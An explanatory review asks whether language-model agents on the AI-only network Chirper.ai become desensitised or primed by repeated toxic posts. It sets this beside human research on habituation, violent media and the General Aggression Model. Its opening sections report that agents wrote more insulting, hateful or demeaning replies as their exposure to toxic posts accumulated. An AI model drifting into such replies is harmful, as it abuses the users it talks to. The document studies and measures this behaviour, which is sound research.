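# Repeated toxic input and language-model agents: desensitisation, priming and the human evidence

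## What do habituation, desensitisation and priming mean, for people and for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, acts repeatedly in some environment, for example by reading posts on a social network and writing replies. Suppose an agent reads twenty hostile posts in a row and answers each one. The twenty-first post is a mild question about whether bread needs a hot oven. The agent may answer as it would have without the hostile posts, or it may be curt or insulting. If the twenty-first post were another insult instead, the agent might object to it less than it did to the first.

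Psychologists use the terms habituation, sensitisation, desensitisation and priming for changes in how people and animals respond after earlier exposure to something. The terms overlap, and researchers use them in different ways. Whether any of them fits a language model became a practical question when Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, studied Chirper.ai, a social network on which every account is an AI agent. They found that agents were more likely to write toxic replies (insulting, hateful, threatening or demeaning ones) as their encounters with toxic posts accumulated, and they likened this pattern to findings about people.

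### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response because the stimulus repeats. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, by Davis and Egger, introduces it with the example of a cat that turns its head toward a ringing bell, but turns less often and less far when the bell rings repeatedly. Two other possible explanations are that the cat's hearing has adapted to the sound or that its muscles are tired. Electrical recordings count against adaptation, since the bell still produces the same activity early in the auditory pathway. A different stimulus still triggers the full head turn, which counts against fatigue. Under the definition that Rankin and colleagues published in 2009, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, a decline in response from repeated stimulation counts as habituation only if neither sensory adaptation nor fatigue explains it.

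Thompson and Spencer had listed nine signs of habituation in 1966. Rankin and colleagues revised the list and added a tenth, and Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, reproduce the whole set. The response declines with repetition, often steeply at first and then levelling off. It recovers, at least partly, when the stimulus stops for a while. It also returns after a different and usually strong stimulus: a mouse runs past the cat, and at the next ring the head turns again. This is dishabituation. The decline is also specific to the stimulus, at least to some degree, so that a cat that ignores the bell may still turn toward a new sound. A tired animal would respond less to everything. (The 1966 list stressed the other side of the same fact, that habituation spreads to similar stimuli. How far it spreads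 is a matter for measurement.)

The remaining signs concern rates and durations. Habituation is faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and a very intense stimulus may produce none. By that rule, a mild insult should lose its effect sooner than a death threat. Habituation also comes faster after earlier rounds of repetition and rest. Repetition that continues after the response has reached its lowest level can delay recovery. The dishabituating stimulus becomes less effective with repeated use. Some effects of habituation last for days or weeks.

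Only decline and recovery are strictly necessary, according to Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*. They also work out about the smallest system that shows both. It has one internal quantity, *x*, a leaky record of recent stimulation:

dx/dt = βu − αx

Here *u* is the strength of the stimulus, β sets how fast the record fills and α how fast it drains. The response is

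y = u / (1 + x^N)

where *N* is at least 1. Take *N* = 1 and a stimulus of strength 1. With an empty record the response is 1; when *x* has risen to 1 the response is a half, and when *x* has risen to 3 it is a quarter. Stop the stimulus and *x* drains away, so the next response is large again.

These equations don't require a nervous system. Smart and colleagues cite the single-celled *Stentor coeruleus*, which contracts when mechanically disturbed but does so less with repetition, and an electronic circuit in which a capacitor serves as the leaky record. An agent's lack of a body therefore doesn't rule out habituation, but the agent would need a record that drains as *x* does.

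### Sensitisation, and two processes at once

Sensitisation is the opposite change, in which a response grows stronger after repeated or intense stimulation. In *Habituation*, Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed a dual-process theory in which repeated stimulation starts one process that weakens the response and another that strengthens it. The two processes develop independently, and the observed behaviour is their net result. The evidence came from the leg-withdrawal reflex in cats whose spinal cords had been severed from the brain, and from the startle response of intact rats to loud sounds.

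In *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, Poon and Young (2006) explain that the theory places habituation in the direct path from stimulus to response, and sensitisation in a side system that sets the animal's general arousal, or readiness to respond. They dispute this division, partly because both changes can occur at the same junction between nerve cells in a frog's spinal reflex. The looser claim that a flat or falling response can hide a rising process does not depend on where the processes occur.

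That claim makes measurement difficult. A strong stimulus may produce little decline because sensitisation masks the habituation, and Davis and Egger point out that no single measure of behaviour can separate the two. They describe experiments in which the method of testing reversed the result. Animals' responses fell faster during repetition of weak stimuli than of strong ones, but when all the animals were later given the same test stimulus, those exposed to the strong series showed the larger change. Varying the spacing of the stimuli produced a similar reversal. The change during exposure is therefore separate from the effect that remains afterwards, and measuring the latter requires giving every subject the same test. In the opening case, the question about bread could serve as that test if another copy of the agent also answered it without having read the twenty hostile posts.

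### Desensitisation and priming

In research on violence, desensitisation means a reduced emotional, physiological or evaluative reaction to violence or hostility after exposure to it. *This is your brain on violent video games* (Engelhardt, Bartholow and colleagues, 2011) describes the theory as a kind of habituation, in which people at first react to blood and gore with negative thoughts, feelings and bodily responses, and repeated exposure weakens these reactions. A second step links the weaker reaction to aggression, since someone who no longer recoils from violence may have weaker inhibitions against it and less empathy with its victims. This step needs separate evidence, because a person could stop reacting to insults without ever insulting anyone.

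The reaction that weakens varies from study to study. In *The effect of video game violence on psychological desensitization*, Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman (2007) studied physiological desensitisation, which they define as less bodily arousal at real violence after exposure to screen violence. *A Four-Wave Cross-Lagged Study of Exposure to Violent Contexts*, which concerns school bullying, examines cognitive desensitisation, in which people come to hold more approving beliefs about violence and find more justifications for it. Someone could become cognitively desensitised without any reduction in bodily arousal.

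In priming, a stimulus makes related thoughts or responses more likely for a while. This happens more quickly than habituation or desensitisation. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* summarises the version common in aggression research, in which even brief exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, and people in that state tend to read ambiguous remarks as hostile. Because priming involves no dulling, they may still dislike hostility as much as before.

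Research on habituation also uses the word "priming", but for something that weakens a response. In Allan Wagner's theory, a stimulus is "primed" when short-term memory already holds a representation of it, and a primed stimulus has less effect when it arrives. In one of Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues' simulations of the theory, the second of two identical stimuli, 32 time steps after the first, produces a peak of activity about half as high. In Wagner's sense, the first hostile post would prime an agent to react less to the second, while in the sense used by aggression researchers, it would prime the agent to reply in kind. From here on, "priming" has the aggression researchers' meaning.

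### What an agent has in place of a nervous system

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, and ordinary use does not change them. An agent that has read twenty hostile posts therefore runs on the same weights as before. The posts change its context, which is the text the model reads when it produces a reply. The context usually includes instructions and some earlier messages, and often a description of the character the agent is to play. Many agents also have persistent memory, which consists of notes, summaries or logs that software keeps outside the model and puts back into the context later.

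With the weights fixed, the twenty hostile posts can affect the reply about bread only through text in the context. One agent's context may still contain all the posts, word for word. Another agent may start each reply from a fresh context with no memory, so the posts cannot affect the twenty-first reply, even if the agent's record shows that it was exposed to them. A third may start afresh but with a saved note that people on this network are rude. On Chirper.ai, human users write the agents' initial descriptions, and the agents then run by themselves. Coppolillo and colleagues had no access to the agents' memory mechanisms, so they could not tell which of these arrangements produced a given reply.

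Recovery is a problem for the comparison with habituation. The sign on the list is recovery through rest alone, and language models have no counterpart to the draining of *x*. Almost all current ones are transformers, whose attention mechanism retrieves material from anywhere in the context according to its content. Smart and colleagues write that, by design, a transformer's dependence on its context does not decay with distance. If nobody posts for a week, the insults in an agent's context are still there. The agent's response can recover when software removes the old posts or, perhaps, when enough friendly text is added, but both are interventions. Smart and colleagues describe a close parallel in electronics, a nickel oxide device that responds less and less to pulses of hydrogen. A pulse of ozone restores its response, much as clearing the context can restore an agent's, but simply withholding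 the hydrogen does not restore it within the time of the experiment.

Researchers also have to measure the reply, mostly with a toxicity classifier, a separate program that scores a text. Coppolillo and colleagues used Detoxify, a small language model trained on toxic comments, which scores each text from 0 to 1. In their study, the stimulus is the post that an agent comments on, and the response is the comment. They counted either as toxic if its score was above the 90th percentile of all scores, which makes about one text in ten toxic by definition. They reached the same findings with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The score describes only the text and gives no information about why the model produced it.

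Cumulative exposure and per-reply risk are both calculated from these scores and are easy to confuse. Cumulative exposure is the number of toxic stimuli an agent has met before the current one. Per-reply risk is the probability that a given reply is toxic, which differs from the probability that the agent has produced at least one toxic reply so far. An agent with a constant 5% risk per reply, whatever it reads, has a 64% chance of at least one toxic reply in its first 20 (1 − 0.95^20). That chance rises simply because the agent replies more, so only a rise in per-reply risk would indicate a change in its behaviour.

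### Four meanings of "desensitised"

Someone who calls the agent desensitised after its twenty hostile posts could have any of four changes in mind.

The agent may object less as the insults continue, for example by asking the other party to stop after the first insult but letting the twentieth pass. This is the closest parallel to habituation, since a visible response fades with repetition. However, the agent might also stop objecting because its earlier objections are in its context and another would be repetitive.

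An agent that has read a series of toxic posts may rate the twentieth as less toxic than it would rate the same post in a fresh context. This resembles the evaluative side of human desensitisation, and researchers can test for it because models are already competent raters. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) gave several models toxic and harmless sentences from ToxiGen, a standard dataset, and concluded that the models reliably tell the two apart.

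A third possibility is that the pattern of activity inside the model that marks a text as hostile grows weaker with repetition. This is the closest analogue to a weaker brain response in people, though a loose one. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads (small components that carry information from earlier words to the current one) that are both necessary and sufficient for toxic output. Intervening on those heads reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than earlier methods did. That work concerns the toxic text a model writes, so whether its internal response to toxic text it *reads* weakens with repetition would have to be measured separately.

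Finally, the agent may write more toxic replies. In the human research this corresponds to aggression, which desensitisation theory treats as a consequence of dulled responses. Calling an agent desensitised on this ground alone assumes that dulling led to the toxic replies, without showing that any dulling occurred. The label also conflicts with the older vocabulary, because if the response in question is the toxic reply, its growth with repetition looks like sensitisation.

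The four changes can occur separately. An agent could rate the twentieth toxic post as harshly as the first and still answer it with an insult, or it could stop commenting on abuse without becoming abusive.

### Why more toxic replies fit both explanations

A small calculation shows how desensitisation and priming can end in the same place. Suppose that the chance of a toxic reply depends on the balance between a pull toward hostile language, *h*, and a restraint against it, *r*:

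p = 1 / (1 + e^(r − h))

In this invented example, restraint exceeds the pull toward a toxic reply by 3 units, and the chance of such a reply is about 4.7%. If the twenty posts reduce restraint by one unit, as desensitisation would, the chance rises to about 11.9%. It rises by the same amount if they instead increase the pull by one unit, as priming would. Whatever the numbers, the replies alone can't show which happened, because one observed rate cannot determine two unknown quantities.

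Researchers who study people face the same problem and deal with it by measuring something besides aggression. A doctoral dissertation, *The effect of violent video game exposure on emotion modulation of startle*, compares desensitisation and priming as rival routes from violent games to aggression. Both routes predict more aggression, so measuring aggression alone could not distinguish them. The test was therefore the startle reflex, which negative emotion enlarges. Priming should make people startle more at violent pictures after play, and desensitisation should make them startle less. The startles were smaller, as desensitisation predicts.

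An agent has no startle reflex, so the second measurement has to come from its objections, its ratings or its internal activity. Coppolillo and colleagues scored the agents' comments only for toxicity. They could also have used the same comments to measure how often an agent objected to what it had read, and whether it objected less as the hostile posts went on.

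## Does repeated exposure to violence dull people's reactions?

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have had people watch violent films or play violent games, then recorded their heart rate, sweating, brain activity and opinions of victims. In many of these experiments, people reacted less to violence soon afterwards. Whether the change lasts is much less certain, because most experimenters tested people shortly after exposure, and the most careful experiment on longer-term effects found no dulling.

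### Twenty minutes of a violent game

The experiment by Carnagey and colleagues is typical of the short-term research. According to CBS News' *Video Games Numb Players To Violence*, 257 college students (124 men and 133 women) each played one of eight games, some violent and some not, for 20 minutes. They then watched ten minutes of real violence on videotape while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating and indicates arousal. Those who had played a violent game had lower heart rates and skin conductance during the videotape.

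The violent and nonviolent games may also have differed in pace and difficulty. One remedy is to compare violent and nonviolent versions of the same game. Szycik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2017), in *Lack of Evidence That Neural Empathic Responses Are Blunted in Excessive Users*, cite two experiments that did this and found no difference in heart rate or skin conductance.

*Hostile and Hardened?* describes another experiment, in which forty-two men spent 20 minutes playing either a high-violence or a low-violence version of a first-person shooter and then looked at photographs. The men who had played the more violent version showed weaker skin-conductance responses to aversive pictures (desensitisation) but stronger responses to aggressive cues (sensitisation). The two groups' ratings of how the pictures made them feel did not differ. An average over all the pictures might have hidden both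 changes. The result also suggests that desensitisation and priming can occur together, because the same 20 minutes of play may dull a person to suffering and make them more alert to aggression.

Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether playing violent games dulls the brain's response to violent pictures. They recruited students from the top and bottom quarters of a pool of more than 2,000, ranked by past play of violent games, and analysed the results of 64. Each student played a violent or a nonviolent game for 25 minutes. The researchers had tested the games beforehand to check that they were about equally enjoyable, arousing and frustrating, which partly answers the worry about pace and difficulty. The students then viewed neutral and violent photographs while scalp electrodes recorded the P3 (also called the P300), a change in voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after a picture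 appears and is larger when the picture matters to the viewer. Engelhardt and colleagues treat a small P3 to a violent picture as a sign that the viewer feels less urge to withdraw from it.

Among students with little past exposure, the P3 to violent pictures averaged 11.9 microvolts after a violent game and 15.4 after a nonviolent one. The difference is 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. Among the experienced players, the type of game made no reliable difference (9.1 microvolts after a violent game and 7.8 after a nonviolent one). Their responses may already have been so low that another 25 minutes of violent play could not reduce them further.

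### Several films over several days

Twenty minutes of play is a single, short exposure. Daniel Linz, Edward Donnerstein and Steven Penrod came closer to repeated exposure in *The Effects of Multiple Exposures to Filmed Violence Against Women* (1984), where they showed men whole films on different days. By the end, men who had seen five films reacted to them less negatively and considered them less violent and less degrading to women.

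In a later experiment with comparison films, *Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Violent and Sexually Degrading Depictions of Women*, Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod (1988) had men watch either two or five films of one kind: violent "slasher" films, nonviolent pornography or nonviolent teenage sex comedies. The five slasher films were spread over two weeks. The men then watched a re-enacted rape trial, which they were told was part of an unrelated study. As they watched more films, the slasher viewers became less anxious and depressed by them, and they later felt less sympathy for the woman in the trial. Men who had seen the nonviolent sexual films did not differ from men who had seen no films in their answers about the trial. The violence therefore seems to have mattered more than the sexual content.

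Empathy with rape victims in general fell only after the longer series of films. Linz adds in the overview *Desensitization and Media Effects* that a single film did not produce the effects on judgements of victims. In *Women's Reaction to Sexually Aggressive Mass Media Depictions* (Krafka, Linz and colleagues, 1997), female students watched one film a day for four days and then acted as jurors in a simulated trial. Linz reports that those who viewed sexual violence responded as the men had.

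These results could occur without any loss of feeling. Someone who has just watched a series of murders may rate a survivor's injuries as less severe because the murders have changed what "severe" means on the scale. Researchers have to measure judgements and bodily reactions in the same people to find out whether judgements change because the body reacts less.

Linz, Donnerstein and Adams (1989) tested this with 63 men in *Physiological Desensitization and Judgments About Female Victims of Violence*. For 90 minutes, 34 of the men watched scenes from slasher films and the other 29 watched exciting or erotic scenes without violence. They all then saw two clips, each about five minutes long, in which a man attacks a woman. During the most violent part of the first clip, the slasher viewers' heart rates averaged 71.7 beats per minute and the other men's averaged 77.5. The second clip produced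 a gap of similar size that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The slasher viewers also rated the women as less injured, with an average score of 29.6 against 31.9.

Both the men's bodily reactions and their judgements had changed, but the two changes appeared to be unrelated. When the researchers divided the men in half by how strongly their hearts had responded, the two groups gave similar judgements of the victims and attackers. Linz and colleagues concluded that physiological desensitisation and evaluation may be fairly independent, and suggested that repeated viewing changes people's definition of violence. However, this comparison included only about 40 men, so it could easily have missed a weak link between the two changes.

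Other results from the same experiment fit poorly with a general numbness. Sympathy for the victims was almost identical in the two groups, although Linz's later overview says the experiment found less sympathy. The slasher viewers also held the attackers *more* responsible, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. Ninety minutes of murders had already put the slasher viewers in a worse mood before the two clips began. During the clips, their average hostility went from 12.8 to 11.9, while the control group's rose from 8.1 to 10.7. The lack of a rise among the slasher viewers is therefore not clear evidence of indifference, since they started out more hostile and their average was still higher at the end.

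### People with years of exposure

Researchers can't assign people to years of exposure to violence, so they study habitual exposure by comparing people whose lives or tastes already differ. This makes it hard to separate the effects of exposure from differences that were there beforehand.

Bartholow, Bushman and Sestir (2006), in *Chronic violent video game exposure and desensitization to violence*, found that habitual players of violent games had smaller P300 responses to violent pictures. Engelhardt and colleagues found the same pattern, with P300 responses averaging 8.4 microvolts in experienced players and 13.6 in inexperienced ones. This gap of 1.30 standard deviations is larger than the one that 25 minutes of play produced, but they compared only the top and bottom quarters of players, and leaving out the middle half makes the difference look bigger. They also accept that some unmeasured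 trait may both attract people to violent games and reduce their P300 response.

People with an aggressive temperament can respond weakly to violence. *Reactions to Media Violence* compares aggressive with non-aggressive men. The aggressive men's systolic blood pressure fell steadily as they watched violent scenes, while the other men's rose. The aggressive men also reported feeling less nervous and upset, and more "inspired" and "determined". The article presents these results as support for desensitisation, but they could equally mean that aggressive men found the scenes less threatening from the start.

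Exposure to real violence has more complicated effects. Mrug, Madan and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional and Physiological Desensitization to Real-Life and Movie Violence*, asked 209 college students how much violence they had been exposed to in real life and on screen. They then randomly assigned them to watch violent scenes or nonviolent action scenes, measured their blood pressure during viewing and asked after each clip how distressed they were. Empathy was higher in students with medium exposure to violence than in those with low exposure, but declined at higher levels. Testing only for a straight-line relationship could have missed this rise and fall. Among men with high exposure to real-life violence, distress fell as the violent clips went on, whereas it rose among men with less exposure. Yet students with more exposure to real violence also reported *more* symptoms of post-traumatic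 stress, so people can apparently become less upset by violent films while still suffering from violence in their own lives.

Past exposure to screen violence had little relation to the students' emotional functioning but some relation to their blood pressure. Students with medium exposure had smaller rises during the violent scenes than students with low exposure. In those with high exposure, blood pressure rose rapidly and soon fell. This looks more like fast habituation than numbness, since these students still reacted to the opening scenes but their response faded sooner. A single average for the whole session would have hidden this pattern.

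Several studies of habitual exposure have found no dulling. Szycik and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 men who had played violent shooters for at least two hours a day over at least four years, and of 15 men who had never played violent games. To rule out immediate effects, everyone avoided such games for at least three hours beforehand. The men looked at drawings of people in neutral situations or in pain, anger, sadness or fear, and imagined themselves in the same situations. The emotional drawings produced the expected brain activity in both groups, with no reliable difference between them even at a looser statistical threshold. Questionnaires on empathy and aggression showed no difference either, though the players scored higher on antisocial personality.

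This is weak evidence that the two groups are alike. With 15 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. Szycik and colleagues also didn't control for violent films or internet content, so the men who never played may have seen plenty of violence elsewhere. The drawings showed many kinds of distress, so a dulling specific to violence might not have appeared. Other brain-scanning studies have found reduced activity in emotional areas after exposure to violent media, according to *Desensitized gamers?*, a study of violent games and empathy for pain in adolescents.

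*Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* has a more serious problem, because its comparison group also consumed a lot of violent media. Its 54 participants were 27 people who played violent games for at least two hours a day and 27 who never played but spent at least as long watching violent films and series. They had to press a key when a face showed a particular emotion. Both groups recognised happy faces best, with about 93% correct overall, and the players were more accurate in general (84% against 78%). The paper presents this as evidence that violent media do not bias people against positive emotions. However, the study can only compare playing with watching, and cannot show how either group would have done without the exposure. The task also tested whether participants could recognise emotions, not whether they felt anything in response.

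### From dulled feeling to aggression

The second step of desensitisation theory is that a weaker reaction leads to more aggression. Very few experiments have tested this by measuring both in the same people, but Engelhardt and colleagues did. After viewing the photographs, each student competed against an imaginary opponent in a test of reaction speed and chose how loud and how long a blast of noise the opponent would receive after losing. The researchers analysed the choice each student made before the first round, when the opponent had not yet provoked them. Students who had played a violent game chose blasts that were 0.70 standard deviations harsher.

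Inexperienced players with a smaller P3 to violent pictures tended to give harsher blasts. Controlling for the P3 removed much of the game's effect on aggression, as expected if the game raised aggression by dulling players' reactions. The 95% confidence interval for this indirect effect ran from 0.13 to 1.84, which excludes zero but is compatible with anything from a slight effect to a very large one. The experimenters varied only the game, not the P3, so something else that the violent game changed could have both lowered the P3 and raised aggression.

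The results for experienced players are harder to reconcile with the theory. A violent game increased their aggression by about as much as it did for inexperienced players (0.72 standard deviations, against 0.67) but did not reduce their P3, so something else must have made them more aggressive. Their P3 was also much smaller than that of inexperienced players, whichever game they played. If a small P3 were enough to make people aggressive, the experienced players should have been more aggressive overall, but they were not reliably so.

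An earlier experiment did find higher aggression in such players. In *Correlates and Consequences of Exposure to Video Game Violence* (Bartholow, Sestir and Davis, 2005), men with a long history of playing violent games behaved fairly aggressively whichever game they had just played, while a violent game made inexperienced men more aggressive. In a separate survey of 200 male students, past exposure correlated at 0.33 with self-reported physical aggression and at −0.33 with empathic concern (warmth and compassion for others). Lower empathy partly accounted for the link with physical aggression. But the students filled in all the questionnaires at one sitting, so the survey cannot show whether games had lowered their empathy or less empathetic men had chosen the games.

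That survey's figures for verbal aggression are the most relevant to research on toxic language. Exposure correlated with verbal aggression at only 0.19, and the link was no longer significant once Bartholow and colleagues controlled for hostile personality. The link with physical aggression remained significant after that control and several others.

Exposure might also weaken restraint on aggression. *Repeated Exposure to Media Violence Is Associated with Diminished Response* reports that activity in one brain network declined as people watched repeated violent scenes. The network includes the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that may stop a perceived threat from triggering an aggressive reaction. The decline could plausibly reduce restraint, but it does not establish that anyone later behaves more aggressively.

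Helping is another separate outcome. Carnagey and colleagues discuss how desensitisation might make people less helpful, but their experiment measured only bodily arousal. Bartholow and colleagues cite a 2004 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that linked violent games to less helpful behaviour. Researchers disagree about how far such findings can be trusted, and even a well-established link would not show that desensitisation explains it.

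### How long the dulling lasts

Linz's overview describes a 1995 experiment in which Charles Mullin and Linz tested recovery directly. As participants watched a series of sexually violent films, their emotional responses and self-reported arousal declined, and they rated the films as less violent. Three days after the last film, they expressed less sympathy for victims of domestic violence than people who had seen no films, and rated the victims' injuries as less severe. Five days after it, they were as sensitive to the victims as the comparison group. Their sympathy recovered with time away from the films and no other intervention, as responses do in habituation.

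Linz's overview compares repeated viewing with exposure therapy, in which patients face what frightens them until they no longer fear it. Five days is short for an effect of that kind, because the therapy would be of little use if the fear came back within a week.

Most of the video-game experiments tested people straight after play, so they could not have detected a recovery. Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, point out that priming and stress reactions are also present then and can last from minutes to hours. A lower heart rate ten minutes after a game might therefore reflect a temporary state. The researchers designed their own experiment to look for changes that build up over days or weeks.

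Eighty-nine men with little or no experience of violent games took part in the study. Over two weeks, 45 of them played a very violent version of *Grand Theft Auto V*. They were told to kill as many characters as possible, and killed 2,845 on average. The other 44 played the same game with the violence removed and took photographs of the characters instead. Before and after the two weeks, each man lay in a brain scanner while a person working with the researchers appeared to receive painful or painless electric shocks. The men rated how painful each shock was for that person and how unpleasant it was for themselves. They also rated how unpleasant they found violent and neutral pictures.

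Lengersdorff and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas a study that fails to find an effect may simply have been too small. The ratings of the other person's pain were about 3 times as likely if violent play had no effect as if it reduced empathy. The ratio was nearly 8 for the unpleasantness the men themselves felt, and between 6 and 7 for their reactions to violent pictures. On a 100-point scale, the gap between ratings of painful and painless shocks shrank by only 1.6 points more in the violent-play group. The brain scans also supported no effect, but less strongly, with three of the six comparisons in areas associated with empathy inconclusive by the researchers' own standard.

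An earlier experiment that Lengersdorff and colleagues discuss also found no significant effect on empathy after two months, but the researchers had not checked how much participants played or whether they committed any violence in the game. Neither experiment rules out effects in other groups or after years of play, and Lengersdorff and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own. The result also does not contradict the slasher-film research, because a game in which the player does the killing differs from a film that dwells on a victim's terror.

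The evidence is strongest for a temporary change. After violent games or films, people often react less to violent images within the same session, and after several films they may judge victims less sympathetically for a few days. The evidence for lasting dulling comes mostly from comparing people whose exposure already differed before the research began. The two-week experiment avoided that problem and found no lasting dulling.

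## How does the General Aggression Model link exposure to aggression, and how well is it supported?

Dulled reactions are only one way that exposure to violence might make people aggressive. The psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman combined several of these ways in the General Aggression Model. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as behaviour meant to harm another person who wants to avoid the harm, which includes insults as well as blows. One part of the model describes a single encounter, and the other describes how many encounters gradually change a person.

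### A single episode

Anderson and Bushman call one cycle of a social encounter an episode. Their example is a bump in a crowded room. Suppose Daniel is standing in a busy bar when a stranger knocks his arm and spills his drink.

The episode begins with two kinds of input, the person and the situation. The first is Daniel's traits, beliefs, attitudes and goals, perhaps including a belief that a man must answer any slight. The second includes the bump, the heat, the alcohol and any reminders of violence, such as a film he has just watched. Anderson and Bushman count insults as provocation, which they consider perhaps the most important single cause of human aggression.

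These inputs change Daniel's internal state through three connected routes: thoughts, feelings and arousal. The heat makes him irritable. If his heart is still beating fast from running for the bus, that arousal can strengthen whatever he is already inclined to do, and he may mistake the arousal for anger. The film works mainly through his thoughts. The model draws on a theory of memory in which related concepts are linked, so activating "gun" also partly activates "shoot" and "hurt". The model uses this spread of activation to explain priming, which occurs in the first moments of an episode.

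Next, Daniel interprets the bump. This immediate appraisal is automatic and depends heavily on what he was already thinking. He will probably take the bump as deliberate if his thoughts were aggressive, but as an accident if he was thinking about how full the bar is. Psychologists call the first interpretation a hostile attribution, and some people make it habitually. It can bring anger and a plan to retaliate.

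Daniel reconsiders only if he has enough time and mental capacity, and if his first appraisal is both important and unsatisfying to him. Otherwise he acts on impulse, and may either shove the stranger or shrug off the incident. If he reconsiders, he may notice that somebody pushed the stranger. But reappraisal doesn't always calm people. Daniel might remember earlier humiliations, become angrier and deliberately take revenge. Whatever he does, the stranger's reaction becomes an input to the next episode.

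The account of restraint is the least developed part of this sequence. Gagnon, Quansah and McNicoll (2022), in *Cognitive Control Processes and Defense Mechanisms That Influence Aggressive Reactions*, point out that the model provides little information about how reappraisal holds back an aggressive impulse. This gap matters for the study of desensitisation, which is supposed to raise aggression partly by weakening restraint.

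### From many episodes to a changed person

Daniel also learns from each episode. Suppose he grows up around people who settle arguments by fighting, and watches thousands of films in which the hero does the same. He learns a script, a remembered sequence he uses to recognise what kind of situation he is in and what people do in it. In this script, someone shows disrespect, the other man hits him, and the disrespect stops. Rehearsal strengthens the links within the script and connects it to more cues, so more situations can bring it to mind. An idea that a single film makes briefly accessible can become accessible all the time if enough episodes activate it.

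In *Violent video games exposure and aggression*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) list five lasting changes in the model: aggressive beliefs and attitudes, a tendency to perceive aggression, an expectation of aggression, aggressive scripts, and desensitisation. Anderson and Bushman regard such changes as personality changes. Daniel now enters every episode more ready to see an insult and respond to it. His surroundings change too, because peaceful friends begin to avoid him and he spends more time with aggressive people, who provoke him more often.

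Priming and desensitisation therefore work on different timescales in the model. Anderson, Berkowitz, Donnerstein and colleagues (2003) make the same division in *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, attributing short-term effects to priming, arousal and automatic imitation, and long-term effects to learned scripts and beliefs and to weaker emotional reactions.

The evidence on desensitisation does not fit this division well. Experimenters have found weaker bodily reactions after only 20 minutes of playing a violent video game, while the careful two-week experiment by Lengersdorff and colleagues found no lasting loss of empathy. A slow change can also have causes other than desensitisation. Someone who throws punches more readily at 30 than at 20 may have rehearsed an aggressive script or come to expect attacks.

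The General Aggression Model includes so many routes from exposure to aggression that almost any rise in aggression is compatible with it, and evidence against one route does not rule out the others. Researchers can learn more by testing each link separately.

### Do hostile words prime hostile judgements?

The best-known evidence that priming affects interpretation is an experiment that Srull and Wyer published in 1979. Participants turned jumbled words into short sentences. For one group, 80% of the sentences described hostile acts, such as breaking someone's nose, and for another only 20% did. Participants then read, in what seemed to be a separate study, about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could be read as hostile or not. For example, he insisted that a waitress replace dirty silverware. The 80% group rated Donald about 3 points more hostile than the 20% group did, on a scale from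 0 to 10.

That is a huge effect from a small experiment. Srull and Wyer divided 96 people among 24 combinations of conditions, four in each, and Wyer later said the published statistics might contain an error. Still, many researchers reported similar effects, and a 2004 meta-analysis put the average at 0.35 standard deviations.

McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the central comparison in 26 laboratories with more than 7,000 people. They fixed their methods and analyses in advance and consulted Wyer about the changes they had to make. They renamed Donald "Ronald" in case readers thought of Donald Trump. The main analysis covered 5,610 people from the 22 laboratories with enough participants. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16). The same people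 rated a list of ambiguous acts 0.08 points less hostile, a difference compatible with zero.

Srull and Wyer had tested people in a laboratory in groups of four to eight, but the replication took place in lecture halls, where distractions could have weakened the priming. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) therefore repeated the test in 29 laboratories. It also gave the control group no hostile sentences, to sharpen the contrast between the groups. In addition to this close replication, each laboratory ran a second version with sentences and a story that it had tried out on local participants. The effects were 0.09 standard deviations in the close replication and 0.05 in the second version, and neither differed reliably from zero. If the true effect were 0.09, an experimenter would need about 1,900 people in each group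 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few minutes with hostile phrases noticeably changes how people judge a stranger. They are much weaker evidence about Daniel, because nobody insulted or jostled the participants.

A violent film or game is also a stronger stimulus than a list of jumbled phrases. *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals*, a meta-analysis, found that people with more exposure to violent media made more hostile interpretations. The link appeared in experiments, one-time surveys and studies that followed people over time, and there was no sign that journals had favoured positive results. This is better support for this part of the model, though the 2004 average for hostile priming also looked solid until the large preregistered replications cast doubt on it.

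### The weapons effect

A related dispute is whether merely seeing a weapon makes people more aggressive. In 1967, Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage gave 100 male students either one or seven electric shocks, supposedly from another student, and then let them give shocks in return. Some men had a rifle and a revolver near the shock key; others saw badminton racquets or nothing. The men who had received seven shocks gave the most shocks back when the guns were there. Anderson and Bushman use the guns as an example of a cue that primes aggressive thoughts and so raises aggression.

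Other researchers had trouble repeating the effect, but a 1990 meta-analysis seemed to settle the matter in its favour, and few experimenters went on to measure its influence on behaviour. The psychologist Arlin James Benjamin later led an updated meta-analysis, which Bushman co-authored. The journal attached an expression of concern to the first version because the researchers had found a coding error in their database, as Retraction Watch reported in *After losing two video game-violence papers, co-author's weapons paper is flagged* (2017).

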